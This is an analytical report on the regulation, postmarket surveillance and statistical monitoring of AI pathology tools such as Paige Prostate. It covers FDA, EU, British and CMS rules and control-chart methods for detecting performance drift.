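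Specificity was 96.7% on slides from the US centre but 91.9% on slides from elsewhere. The summary attributes the false alarms to flaws such as pen marks and blur from uneven tissue thickness. It suggests that differences in patients and slide preparation may explain the gap. So there was some sign before the tool went on sale that its accuracy depended on the laboratory.

A smaller study tested whether the software's result stayed the same when different operators scanned the same slide on three machines. The software was right on every scan of the 35 cancer slides. It made seven errors in 108 scans of the 36 benign slides, and these were spread over six slides. It did not misread any slide on all three scanners, so the result for one benign slide in six depended on the scan.

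All three scanners were at the US centre, and Paige.AI used a single scanner for its main accuracy study. Although the glass slides came from hundreds of places, the images did not, so these studies did not really test the tool on slides that a customer had scanned on its own machine.

The last study measured how the tool affected pathologists' accuracy. Sixteen pathologists, including two prostate specialists, read 527 slides, 171 with cancer. They read each slide unaided and then immediately again with the software's output. Average sensitivity rose from 89.5% to 96.8%, a gain of 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 11.4). Specificity barely changed. Individual gains in sensitivity ranged from 0.6 to 24 points, averaging 2.9 for the specialists and 8.0 for the generalists.

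The benefit to patients would probably be smaller than these figures. The study counted "defer for more information" as a positive answer, and most of the gain came from pathologists changing "no cancer" to "defer". They changed "no cancer" to "cancer" on only 1.6% of cancer slides. About half the cancers were tiny, and the pathologists could not order the extra stains they would use in practice. A patient usually has 12 to 14 samples taken, often with cancer in several, so missing it in one may not change the diagnosis. The FDA concluded that the benefit per patient would likely be "substantially lower than 7.3%". Some of the gain may also have come from looking twice, since no comparison group took a second look without the software.

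Even so, this evidence is substantial, and a small hospital couldn't reproduce it. It is also better than the evidence for many medical AI products. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the devices the FDA had cleared by December 2025 to registered prospective trials. Those devices come from all of medicine, so the figures are weak evidence about pathology in particular.

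### What the manufacturer owes afterwards

The FDA put Paige Prostate in class II, its middle risk category, and set "special controls" that later products of the same type must also meet. CAP's *FDA Down Classifies AI Software Algorithm Devices* notes that this gives manufacturers a less burdensome route to clearance. Innolitics records that Ibex's Galen Second Read took that route.

Discoveries in Health Policy's *Understanding FDA Regulatory Documents for Digital Pathology* (2026) reproduces the controls. Before sale, the manufacturer must train the software on slides that vary in fixation and processing, test it across scanners and sites, and compare pathologists' accuracy with and without it. The label must name the scanner and intended users, describe when the tool may fail, and tell pathologists to use it alongside a complete evaluation of the slide. Paige Prostate's instructions also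 require the pathologist to finish reading the slide before seeing the output. The FDA authorised a fixed version of the software, 2.1.501, which does not learn from the cases it analyses.

None of these controls requires the manufacturer to measure the tool's accuracy in customers' laboratories after sale. The manufacturer must have a plan for maintaining the software, but that plan mainly covers cybersecurity and problems such as lost or corrupted images. It must also state on the label that users should use safeguards such as quality control to make sure their interpretations are valid. The FDA thus assumes that a competent laboratory is doing some of the checking.

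Prognostic tools have a separate category. The FDA (2025) placed ArteraAI Prostate in class II in a letter dated July 31, 2025. Discoveries in Health Policy found that the published federal code still had only an empty placeholder for the category in May 2026, when the FDA cleared a second Artera product, this one for breast cancer.

After sale, AI diagnostic tools are subject to the general rules for medical devices. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association lists the main quality-system duties as gathering feedback, handling complaints, controlling faulty products and making improvements, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. A manufacturer must also report to the FDA within 30 days of learning that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would probably do so if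 it happened again. The limit is five working days if urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm to the public. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries, but they can choose whether to report malfunctions.

The FDA can order a further surveillance study for some class II devices. Its published conditions for Paige Prostate do not include one.

### The 2025 request for comment

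The FDA has acknowledged that testing before sale is not enough. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the agency noted that many AI devices are tested mainly retrospectively or against fixed benchmarks, which "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". All of Paige.AI's studies, for example, were retrospective. The FDA asked what people measure once a device is in use, where they get the data, what prompts a closer look, and how users affect performance. It was particularly interested in methods already in use at scale. It set a deadline of December 1, 2025 for comments and stressed that it was not proposing any new policy.

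In one of more than 100 replies, CAP likened the work to pathologists' existing duties. Manufacturers mostly asked the FDA to keep to its existing rules. AdvaMed argued that the quality-system rules already provide for surveillance after sale, and that prescriptive new requirements could harm safety and innovation. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, said manufacturers already collect device logs and complaints. The Health Innovation Alliance, whose members include patient groups and healthcare providers, wanted duties to vary with risk, from compulsory studies for high-risk devices to lighter oversight of administrative software.

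AdvaMed has a reasonable point about the breadth of the existing rules, and a conscientious manufacturer could build good monitoring on them. But a less conscientious one could probably satisfy them by waiting for complaints and dealing properly with any it received.

MDMA's argument about locked models is weaker. It suggested that software that does not change by itself may carry less risk and might not need monitoring after sale. Paige Prostate is locked, so it could qualify. A locked model may give the same answer each time it analyses the same image file, but a laboratory that changes its stain or scanner produces different images. The FDA's request lists changes in patients, clinical practice and input data among the causes of drift. Battiato, Montoya Silva and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *The accuracy–utility gap* that changes in tissue preparation, scanners or patients can invalidate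 earlier evidence about a pathology tool.

The American Hospital Association wanted firmer duties for manufacturers, from periodic revalidation to continuous surveillance depending on risk. It suggested that the FDA focus on tools for diagnosis and treatment, which would include most slide-reading software. Patients who replied wanted more openness. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, pointed out that people may experience a device's error as extra visits, extra tests or confusion, and that traditional reporting rarely captures these effects.

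A year later the FDA had imposed no general duty to monitor AI devices in use. Its most relevant document is a draft guidance from January 2025. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes the draft's advice that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan". The FDA (2025) stated in its notice that the draft was not for implementation. According to RAPS's *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance*, AdvaMed objected that the draft did not fully recognise the existing rules. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the draft was still not final in October 2026, when the FDA made finishing it a top priority for the coming year. Even final guidance would be a recommendation, though companies usually take the FDA's recommendations seriously.

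The FDA has meanwhile kept its premarket checks. In April 2026 it refused a petition to exempt four types of AI device from premarket notification under certain conditions, including radiology software that assesses possible cancers (AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*). In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on generative AI devices, including, again, on how to monitor them after sale.

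The most concrete result so far is an FDA contract with ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit. ECRI (2026) announced the award on December 3, though its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had already described the work in November, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI is looking for US hospitals to help it develop a way to measure AI devices' performance over time in clinical use. Schabacker gave no timetable, budget or hospital names. It is too early to judge the project, but the FDA has evidently decided that it needs help from an outside body and hospitals as well as manufacturers' reports.

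### When the laboratory is the manufacturer

Relying on the manufacturer works only if the manufacturer is separate from the laboratory. Some laboratories design their own tests for in-house use, known as laboratory-developed tests. For decades, the FDA maintained that these tests were medical devices under its authority but generally chose not to enforce its device rules against them.

In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule to end that policy in stages over four years. The first stage, due in May 2025, would have required laboratories to keep complaint files and to report serious incidents, corrections and removals. Laboratories would thus have taken on a manufacturer's post-sale duties before most of them had to seek FDA review.

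The American Clinical Laboratory Association and the Association for Molecular Pathology sued. On March 31, 2025, a federal judge in Texas struck down the entire rule before the first stage began. The court held that a laboratory-developed test is a professional service, not a device, and that Congress had set up a separate system for laboratories under CLIA. The government did not appeal, and the FDA formally restored the earlier text of its regulation that September.

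The ruling's effect on algorithms is less clear because the case did not concern slide-reading AI. It left in place the FDA's authority over manufactured products, such as reagents and instruments, so a company that sells slide-reading software to hospitals still needs authorisation. A laboratory that writes an algorithm and uses it only on its own cases could argue that the algorithm is part of its service, while the FDA could argue that the software is a device.

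If the laboratory's argument is right, there may be no FDA review of the algorithm, no approved label and no duty to report malfunctions to the agency. CLIA would still apply, but it mostly covers whether a test measures accurately and does not require proof that the result is useful for patients. This matters most for prognostic tools, because a laboratory might show that its algorithm gives the same risk score each time without any federal reviewer checking whether the score predicts who will die of the disease.

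A laboratory might also modify a commercial tool, for instance by using it with another make of scanner. The manufacturer's studies then no longer cover the system in use, and the manufacturer may reasonably decline to take responsibility for it, or might never learn of the change. The manufacturer could eventually add support for the scanner itself, perhaps under a predetermined change control plan that the FDA had authorised in advance.

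Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed that Congress write separate rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, instead of regulating it as a commercial device. Three experts backed the plan in RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. Such a law could close part of the gap, but laboratories outside academic centres would need something similar.

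### Duties in Europe and Britain

The European Union's regulation on diagnostic devices requires more of manufacturers after sale than the American rules do. It has applied since May 2022. Matthews and colleagues explain that it will probably put pathology AI in class C, the second-highest risk class, where an outside body must review the evidence. Some products that now belong in class C were certified by their own manufacturers under the older rules. Matthews and colleagues gave May 2026 as the deadline for these products to comply, but a 2024 amendment extended it to the end of 2028 for manufacturers that meet certain conditions. The newer rules on surveillance and incident reports already apply to these products.

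Under the regulation, a manufacturer must actively collect data on its device's performance and update its evidence throughout the device's life. For a class C device, it must also write a safety report at least once a year. It need not report each erroneous result of a kind and frequency that it has already documented, but it must report a significant increase in such results compared with the stated performance. For drift, such an increase is a better reporting trigger than injury or malfunction.

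The EU AI Act will add to these duties. It treats diagnostic AI devices as high-risk if they need outside review, so class C pathology tools should qualify. Their manufacturers will have to collect and analyse performance data systematically. Hospitals will also have duties, including monitoring the tool according to its instructions and telling the manufacturer about risks.

The Act's original text applied these requirements to diagnostic devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2, 2028 at the latest. The following month it proposed moving medical and diagnostic devices to a part of the Act that leaves most requirements to the laws governing those products.

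Great Britain strengthened its surveillance rules on June 16, 2025. Manufacturers must now have a surveillance plan, review the data they collect and report worrying trends. The checks before sale are lighter than the EU's because British law has kept the older classification, which lets manufacturers self-certify most pathology AI. Northern Ireland largely follows the EU's device rules.

| Rules | Routine duty after sale | Deadline for reporting serious incidents |
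|---|---|---|
| US device rules | Handle complaints and feedback within a quality system | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed |
| EU diagnostic device regulation | Collect performance data; yearly safety report for class C | 15 days; 10 for a death or unexpected serious decline in health; 2 for a serious public health threat |
| EU AI Act (not yet in force for these devices) | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the tool's life | For diagnostic devices, adds only breaches of fundamental-rights law |
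| Great Britain | Surveillance plan, periodic reports and trend reports | Same as the EU diagnostic device regulation |

The EU also treats laboratories that build their own tools differently. A hospital laboratory may make and use a device without outside review if, among other conditions, it complies with ISO 15189 or equivalent national rules, reviews its experience with the device and corrects faults. European device law therefore relies partly on the laboratory's quality system for these tools, much as CAP proposes for AI in general.

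The United States makes more evidence about these tools public than Europe or Britain does. The FDA publishes detailed decision summaries, so outsiders can examine Paige Prostate's weaknesses. In 2024, according to Matthews and colleagues, manufacturers in Europe and Britain did not have to publish the evidence behind their certification, even in summary. Laboratories there could therefore find it harder to establish a baseline for measuring a later decline in performance.

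### Errors that nobody reports

Incident reporting depends on someone noticing the error, which is a basic weakness in cancer diagnosis. If a pathologist and the software both miss a small tumour, the pathologist reports the biopsy as benign and nobody has reason to complain. A later biopsy may find the cancer, but the doctors could easily conclude that the first needle missed it. If the pathologist finds a cancer that the software missed, the patient comes to no harm, and a busy pathologist may not think the error worth reporting.

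Even when someone notices a miss, it may look like part of the tool's normal error rate. In its accuracy study, Paige Prostate called nine of 311 cancer slides (2.9%) benign. The true starting rate is probably lower, since the study included many tiny tumours, but at 2.9% a laboratory with 1,000 cancer slides a year would expect about 29 such misses. If the rate doubled, there would be roughly one extra miss every two weeks, and no single case would show that anything had changed. The American Hospital Association also complained that the FDA's reporting form has categories for malfunction, injury and death but none for risks specific to AI. A new category might help with sorting reports, but people would still not report errors they had overlooked.

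ECRI (2026) expanded its problem-reporting network in August to cover AI errors and called for more data on them. Schabacker said in November that reports had begun to arrive. Such reports can identify dramatic or puzzling failures and may reveal the same fault at several hospitals. They can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many cases the tool handled correctly or how many errors went unreported.

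The EU's duty to report an increase in errors partly addresses this in theory, but a manufacturer needs the final diagnoses to count errors. The diagram of Paige Prostate's data flow in the decision summary connects the scanner, image storage, the software and the viewer, but shows no link from the system where the laboratory records its diagnosis. A manufacturer with access to the software's logs could see that the share of suspicious slides had risen from, say, 30% to 36%, but could not tell from the logs alone whether the hospital was seeing more cancer or had started producing blurrier slides.

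With suitable contracts and privacy protections, hospitals could send diagnoses back to manufacturers, and automated monitoring of live cases could tally some of the results. But the final diagnosis is an imperfect reference standard because the pathologist has seen the software's answer by then. Paige Prostate's workflow might help because the pathologist has to reach a decision before turning the tool on. If the viewer stored that first decision, the manufacturer could compare the software with an unaided reading. The laboratory would still have to agree to share it, and pathologists might not want a permanent record of their first impressions.

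A manufacturer that tracks only its software can also miss errors that arise when people use it. Battiato and colleagues cite an experiment in which 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells. In about 7% of consultations, wrong advice from AI led the expert to abandon a correct assessment. Schabacker made the related point that requiring a clinician to look at every X-ray doesn't by itself show how often the clinician catches a serious mistake. To find out, the hospital has to audit the clinicians' reviews, which a manufacturer can't easily do from outside.

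Companies also have a commercial incentive not to look too hard for errors in their products. A company that does may find reasons to restrict or withdraw its product, while a less careful competitor appears safer. Regulators can reduce this incentive by inspecting companies and requiring them to report results, but they still depend heavily on data the companies collect. Independent evidence is scarce. Matthews and colleagues found 23 publications on the European and British products they reviewed, and only four had neither vendor funding nor a vendor author.

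Some manufacturers may be too small to monitor many hospitals well. About half of the 15 companies in that review had fewer than 50 employees. If one closed, its customers could be left with working software and nobody to investigate or correct faults.

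## The Medicare agency's case that image analysis by software is not laboratory testing

CAP's plan to oversee AI tools through laboratory accreditation works only if the software's work counts as laboratory testing. In July 2026, CMS argued that some of that work does not. CMS administers both CLIA and Medicare, so its opinion matters more than most, but it made this argument in a proposal about Medicare payment, not in a change to the laboratory rules.

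### What CMS proposed

Medicare has a separate price list for laboratory tests, the Clinical Laboratory Fee Schedule. According to the law firm WSGR, Medicare pays under this schedule only if a CLIA-certified laboratory performs the test. Hospital outpatient services and doctors' services have their own payment systems, which base prices largely on the labour, equipment and supplies used. These systems suit software badly because an algorithm may cost a great deal to develop but almost nothing for each additional run, and if it replaces some of a doctor's work, a formula based on doctors' work produces a low price.

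CMS proposed a category called "Software as a Medical Service" for software that supports clinical decisions through algorithmic analysis. It would include 36 existing billing codes, including codes for software that reads retinal images and software that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan. Most of these codes already belonged to the hospital outpatient system. Auble (2026), writing for the law firm Reed Smith, explains that 21 of them would move, at roughly their existing prices, to that system's "New Technology" groups, which usually hold procedures without much claims history.

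The more contentious part of the proposal concerned ten other codes, for algorithmic analysis of laboratory data. CMS wanted to move these from the laboratory fee schedule to the same New Technology groups and track the claims with a new marker, "O1". It would treat future codes of this kind the same way. Under the companion proposal on doctors' fees, Medicare's regional contractors would set the price. Much of the list was digital pathology, and ADLM (2026), in its reply to CMS, identified six of the ten codes as image analysis.

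### The reasoning, step by step

Auble's account and the replies to CMS show how the argument runs:

1. A laboratory has already completed a test. It has collected the specimen, run its quality controls, produced a result and interpreted it.
2. Software then analyses the data from that test. CMS held that such secondary analyses "do not require laboratory services or entities, regulated by CLIA, to perform them", a passage that the Association for Molecular Pathology (2026) quotes from the proposed rule.
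3. The laboratory fee schedule is for clinical diagnostic laboratory tests, which need a CLIA-certified laboratory. CMS concluded that the secondary analysis is not such a test.
4. The analysis therefore belongs among "other diagnostic tests", a separate category in Medicare law.
5. Medicare should treat all algorithmic analyses alike, whether the input comes from a laboratory or from an imaging department.

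The last step in CMS's argument is a comparison with software that estimates blood flow from a CT scan of the heart. The hospital has already performed the scan, and the software's estimate is a further service based on it. CMS saw a program that calculates a risk score from a scanned biopsy in the same way. It argued that in both cases the service is the algorithmic analysis, and that the source of the data shouldn't determine how Medicare pays for it.

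Treating pathology software like CT software is reasonable as an argument about payment but much weaker as an argument about CLIA. CLIA never covered CT scans, because a scanner examines the patient and not material taken from the patient, so the comparison can't show that analysis of a biopsy falls outside the law. The images also differ in how well they are standardized. CT scanners report density on a common scale calibrated to water and air, though scans still vary between machines. ADLM points out that digital pathology has no reference standard for the appearance of tissue or the strength of a stain across scanners and staining methods.

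CMS's argument depends mostly on its second step, where "require" could mean two things. CMS is right in the practical sense, because nobody needs a laboratory bench to run a program on an image file. But whether the law requires a certificate depends on whether analysing the image counts as examining material from the human body. The fact that a computer elsewhere could do the work doesn't settle that legal question.

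CMS also had a financial reason. Patients pay no share of the cost of tests on the laboratory fee schedule, and Medicare doesn't have to offset higher spending on them with cuts elsewhere. ADLM quotes the agency's warning that this combination "may create significant vulnerabilities for the Medicare program". The worry seems fair for a service that costs almost nothing to repeat, but it has no bearing on whether the service is a laboratory test.

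### How laboratory groups replied

The Association for Molecular Pathology, whose roughly 3,100 members perform or work with genetic and molecular tests, rejected the split between a test and the analysis of its data, which it called an "inseparable, professional component" of a continuous testing service. It said a CLIA-certified laboratory should remain responsible when software is necessary to produce a reportable result, is integral to interpreting it, and affects patient care. It applied this even to a manufacturer's standalone product, which it said should not be "fully divorced" from a CLIA laboratory.

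ADLM objected that someone has to understand how the laboratory prepared and scanned the tissue to know whether the slide resembles the algorithm's training data. It concluded that the computation is part of the examination and that all six image-analysis codes are laboratory tests. It said the same of a code for a test that grows cells in culture, which is hard to describe as pure software. It accepted CMS's description for one other code.

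This is good evidence that laboratory knowledge matters, but it doesn't quite show that the company running the algorithm must be a laboratory. The people who know the stain best are at the hospital that made the slide. Certifying the company would not give its staff that knowledge, though it would require them to validate the analysis and keep checking it. ADLM has a stronger argument when it asks CMS to explain, before letting uncertified companies do this work, who would make them validate their data, run quality controls and monitor performance.

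In July, the College of American Pathologists (CAP) told its members that CMS wanted standalone algorithmic analyses treated like other diagnostic software (*CMS proposes new payment framework for diagnostic software*, 2026). CAP's later comments opposed moving the laboratory codes but accepted that neither the laboratory nor the hospital payment system suits software well, according to Discoveries in Health Policy's *OPPS Rule* (2026). ChatGPT wrote that summary, so it is weaker evidence than the comment letters. The summary also describes a compromise from the American Clinical Laboratory Association that would tie payment directly to accreditation. The codes would stay on the laboratory schedule, and Medicare would pay for designated software-based services only if a certified and appropriately accredited laboratory performed them.

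Several groups objected to the timing. AABB (2026), which represents blood banks and transfusion services, urged CMS not to finalise the change until it had finished a separate inquiry into CLIA, and warned that the change could shift costs to patients and providers. The Association for Molecular Pathology defended the laboratory fee schedule, arguing that Congress had deliberately based its prices on what private insurers pay, without charging patients a share. It added that in 2026 laboratories were reporting private insurers' prices for the first time since 2017.

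All these groups represent people who perform laboratory tests or earn money from them, so they unsurprisingly prefer the laboratory fee schedule. CMS also has a financial interest, because it has a budget to protect. The argument about timing depends least on anyone's interests, because CMS was asking the public a question it had already answered in its payment proposal.

### Whether an image is material from the body

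CLIA defines a laboratory as a facility that examines materials derived from the human body. On a narrow reading, a company that receives only an image file examines information about the tissue, not the tissue itself. On a broad reading, examining the image is how a digital laboratory examines the tissue. The broad reading fits the work of a pathologist who diagnoses cancer on a screen, which is plainly laboratory work even though the pathologist doesn't handle the tissue.

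CMS could answer that the pathologist is interpreting the specimen for the first time, while secondary software starts from a finished test. Under that distinction, the same algorithm run on the same image would seem to be part of the laboratory test if it ran before the pathologist signed the report but not if it ran the day after, even though the risk of error from a poor stain would be the same.

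Even supporters of the broad reading want the wording changed. The Association for Molecular Pathology asked CMS to clarify that laboratories include facilities that examine information obtained from human material. A 2026 bill, the Enhancing CLIA Act, would add to the definition facilities that examine "patient-specific digital laboratory data", according to Covington (2026). A company without a certificate could argue that Congress wouldn't need to add these words if the law already implied them, though supporters can call the change a clarification of what the law already means.

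The bill would also state that laboratory-developed tests are not medical devices. A laboratory that wrote its own slide-reading algorithm could then more confidently treat it as regulated under CLIA and not by the FDA.

CMS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention raised the question in their July 2026 request for information on CLIA. In a passage that Discoveries in Health Policy (2026) quotes, they described facilities that only process or interpret data, including digital images and calculations of risk, and noted inquiries about "whether these types of data-only facilities require a CLIA certificate". They asked for comments but did not give an answer. The law firm Epstein Becker Green describes the request as a way to gather information before CMS decides what rule changes, if any, to propose. Until CMS or Congress acts, the wording allows both readings.

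### What the payment rules do to CLIA

None of the four changes that Auble lists would amend CLIA. The law applies to laboratories whether or not they bill Medicare, so moving a code to another price list does not change a laboratory's duties under it. The proposal implies a view of what CLIA covers, but that view would not have the force of a CLIA regulation.

Payment still affects who submits to inspection. A company that wants Medicare to pay it from the laboratory fee schedule has to hold a CLIA certificate, even if it doubts that the law applies to its software. According to CMS instructions, Medicare's payment contractors enforce this automatically by checking each claim for a CLIA-covered test against the laboratory's certificate. If CMS removed a code from the schedule and stopped classing it as a laboratory test, companies would lose this incentive to hold a certificate, and contractors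 would no longer check claims under that code for one. A company could also cite the agency's reasoning to justify giving up its certificate.

CMS issued the final outpatient payment rule on November 3, 2026, and announced the final physician rule on November 4. Muoio (2026) reports in *CMS’ final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B* that the outpatient rule kept the major changes that industry had opposed "largely intact", though in a milder form. That description may not cover the ten software codes, since the report's headline is about a drug discount programme and equalising payment between hospitals and other sites. Neither the report's summary nor the headline of CMS's announcement shows whether the agency adopted, changed or dropped the transfer. The July proposal is therefore good evidence of how CMS reasons, but not of what Medicare will pay for in 2027.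 A laboratory that bills one of the codes would need to look it up in the final rule's payment tables.

### Two cases

CMS's argument hardly applies when a hospital laboratory stains and scans a prostate biopsy, runs a detection tool on the image, and has its own pathologist sign the report. The tool runs before there is a diagnosis, so it isn't a secondary analysis of a finished test, and the laboratory needs a certificate for its tissue work anyway.

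In the second case, the hospital has already reported the cancer. It uploads the image to a company whose software scores the risk that the disease will spread. This is close to the situation CMS had in mind, and the company's duties depend heavily on which reading of CLIA is right.

| CLIA duty | Hospital's detection tool | Company's score, if the company is a laboratory | Company's score, if it is not |
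|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | CMS's agent or an accreditor can inspect the hospital laboratory | CMS's agent or an accreditor can inspect the company | No inspection of the company |
| Check before use | Verification, if the software is part of the test system | Verification of an unmodified FDA-authorised tool; fuller validation of any other | None |
| Federally required proficiency test | None for biopsy diagnosis | None for the score | None |
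| Accuracy check at least twice a year | Required for the diagnosis | Required for the score | None |

The hospital's accuracy check could miss a failing tool. If a second pathologist re-reads old biopsies without the software and agrees with the signed reports, the laboratory has confirmed its diagnoses but learned little about how often the first pathologist had to correct the tool. An accreditor such as CAP could ask for a separate check of the tool, and the payment proposal would not prevent this.

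A certificate places real obligations on the company, but its twice-yearly check might only involve re-running stored images, which would not reveal a change in the hospital's stain. An inspector at the company would review the algorithm's records without seeing the staining bench, and an inspector at the hospital, who would see the bench, might never ask about the algorithm's score. Even if both organisations have certificates, someone has to be responsible for the connection between the hospital's staining and the company's algorithm.

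CLIA partly addresses this by allowing a laboratory to refer specimens only to another certified laboratory or one that meets equivalent requirements. It is unclear whether an uploaded image counts as a specimen under this rule. Without waiting for CMS to decide, a cautious hospital could require in its contract a certificate, notice of software changes, and regular comparison of scores on its own slides.

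A company outside CLIA would still have to follow the FDA's rules if it sold its software as a medical device. It might try to avoid them by calling the score a laboratory-developed test under the 2025 Texas ruling, but that ruling rested partly on CLIA's separate system for laboratories. The company would also have trouble making this argument to the FDA if it had told CMS that it was not a laboratory. The greater danger is probably delay, because each agency could assume that the other is responsible while doctors use the score to choose treatment.

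## The case for monitoring live cases instead of testing at intervals

Suppose a laboratory checks its prostate tool every January and July, and in February a new batch of stain starts causing the software to make errors. The July check may reveal the problem, but by then doctors will have acted on five months of reports. Supporters of continuous monitoring think laboratories could often notice sooner, because the software leaves a record of every case that includes the image, the tool's result and, once the pathologist signs the report, a diagnosis to compare with that result.

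*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) treats monitoring as a set of statistical tests of whether data from before and after deployment differ by more than chance. Some tests check for changes in patients or images, and others for a fall in accuracy. Matthew Hanna told Albert that drastic failures, such as those that can follow a change of hospital record system, are easy to notice because almost every case looks wrong. A running count is most useful for gradual drift, which is harder to notice.

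### Checking images and re-running fixed slides

The simplest automated check is for image quality. Staff at the digital laboratory in Oxford had time for only a brief look at each scan, so pathologists found most blurred images during diagnosis. A program called PathProfiler ran there for three weeks in 2023, scoring 1,254 images from urology cases and flagging 83 (Browning, Jesus and colleagues, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Quality Assessment of Histopathology Whole-Slide Images within a Clinical Workflow*). A pathologist found severe problems in 16 of these, minor ones in 26 and nothing significant in 41.

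Almost all of the 41 came from large surgical specimens, while the program's developers had trained it mainly on prostate biopsies. It did much better on those biopsies, where all 26 that it flagged had a real fault, usually poor focus. Cleaning and rescanning the slides improved every image. Many laboratories could probably benefit from such a check. *Use of quality checks and processes across digital histopathology* (Pye, Brettle and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 19 members of a digital pathology consortium and found that rigorous checks were less common after scanning than before it.

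A sharp image can still look unlike the images used in validation. To detect this, a program converts each image into a list of numbers that describes its appearance, then measures how far a new batch lies from a reference batch. Guan and Zhou (2026) tried several such measures in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, using a research model that classifies small image patches as tumour or normal. Their reference images came from three hospitals with the same scanner, and their test images came from two others with different scanners.

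Every measure strongly flagged the images from both new hospitals. On one measure, their distance from the reference was about 130 times what ordinary variation would explain at the first hospital and about 270 times at the second. But accuracy, measured by the area under the curve (1 is perfect sorting and 0.5 is guessing), fell by about 0.25 at the first hospital and rose slightly at the second. An image alarm is therefore a good reason to investigate but weak evidence that the tool is getting worse.

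Guan and Zhou also propose tracking the model's confidence, which requires no diagnosis. At the hospital where accuracy fell, the model's tumour probabilities clustered around 50%. Tracking confidence could be a useful extra check, but it would not detect errors in a tool that remained confident.

Laboratories can also re-run a fixed set of cases, as Pittsburgh does. A laboratory at the Mayo Clinic runs one prepared file at the start of each user's shift and compares the output with a stored copy (Seheult, Otteson and colleagues, 2025, *Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach*). Any difference triggers an alert before staff analyse patients' samples. Every quarter, and after events such as a scanner software update, Geneva University Hospitals use four slides for each scanner model to check a tool that looks for the stomach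 bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* (Janowczyk, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026, *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology*).

Re-running a stored image tests only the software. Rescanning the glass slide also tests the scanner. To test the staining as well, the laboratory would have to cut and stain new sections from stored tissue.

### Counting disagreements

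Laboratories can monitor accuracy more directly by counting how often the tool and the pathologist disagree, but they first need to define a disagreement. At two English hospitals that tried Paige Prostate, the tool and the unaided pathologist graded more than a third of cancers differently at one and about half at the other. They disagreed far less often about whether a case was suspicious. If a laboratory counts both kinds of disagreement together, routine differences over grade could hide a rise in missed cancers.

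The laboratory also needs a record that helps explain each disagreement. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* recommends logging the software version, scanner and stain conditions, image quality, the tool's output and the final diagnosis. It also recommends noting whether and why the pathologist changed the diagnosis after seeing the output.

A control chart then shows whether the disagreement rate is unusually high. Staff plot the rate each month and draw a limit three standard deviations above its usual level. If the usual rate is *p* and the tool analyses *n* cases a month, the limit is *p* + 3√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

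In a hypothetical laboratory, the tool analyses 400 biopsies a month and usually disagrees with the pathologist on 16 of them, or 4%. One standard deviation is about 0.98 percentage points, so an alarm limit three standard deviations above the usual rate is about 6.9%, which 28 disagreements would exceed. If nothing had changed, chance would produce 28 or more disagreements in only about one month in 300.

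A limit this high makes the chart slow to detect small changes. If the disagreement rate doubled to 8%, the chance of an alarm in the first month would be about 80%. If it rose to 6%, the chance would be a little over 20% each month, and the laboratory would wait more than four months on average for an alarm. Janowczyk and colleagues suggest adding the Westgard or Nelson rules, which laboratories and factories already use to spot suspicious patterns, such as a long run of results on one side of the average.

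Hospitals can also use a cumulative sum chart, which keeps a running total that rises when results fit a specified decline better than normal performance, so a small but lasting change adds up. None of these charts identifies the cause of an alarm. The tool may have deteriorated, but the hospital may also have hired a stricter pathologist or begun to see more difficult cases.

### When the pathologist follows the tool

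A more serious weakness is that the pathologist's judgment isn't independent of the tool's. A pathologist who has seen the tool get hundreds of cases right may look less carefully where it finds nothing. If the tool is wrong in a proportion *e* of cases and the pathologist accepts a proportion *a* of those errors, the disagreement rate is roughly *e*(1 − *a*), so the rate can fall because the tool makes fewer errors or because the pathologist accepts more of them.

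In the invented laboratory, suppose the tool's errors rise from 20 to 32 a month while the pathologists become more trusting:

| Each month | At first | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsies | 400 | 400 |
| Wrong answers from the tool | 20 | 32 |
| Wrong answers that pathologists overrule | 16 | 12 |
| Wrong answers that reach the report | 4 | 20 |
| Disagreement rate | 4% | 3% |

Five times as many errors now reach patients' reports, but the chart appears to show a slight improvement. A lower limit would not help much either, because it would lie near 1.1% and raise an alarm only at four or fewer disagreements.

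There is some evidence that pathologists defer to software. Yousef and colleagues describe a study in which AI generally improved accuracy, but in some cases pathologists who relied on it dropped a correct diagnosis of invasive cancer that they had made without it.

The trial of Paige Prostate shows that how often the tool and the signed report disagree could depend on when pathologists see the tool's output. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,049 cases read with the tool at three English hospitals. In one phase, pathologists committed to a diagnosis before opening the tool's output. In a later phase, they could open it at any time. At the two hospitals that completed both phases, the published counts imply that the tool's answer on whether a case was suspicious differed from the signed report in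 33 of 386 cases (8.5%) in the first phase and 15 of 493 (3.0%) in the second.

This drop is consistent with pathologists beginning to defer to the tool, but it's not strong evidence that they had. Pathologists saw the output before signing in both phases, and Browning and colleagues think the small number of benign cases probably explains much of the difference. The share of cases signed out as cancer or suspicious also fell slightly, which one wouldn't expect if pathologists were simply accepting more of the tool's flags. Whatever the cause, an alarm limit set in the first phase would have been far too high in the second, when the rate could have doubled from 3% to 6% and still looked better than normal.

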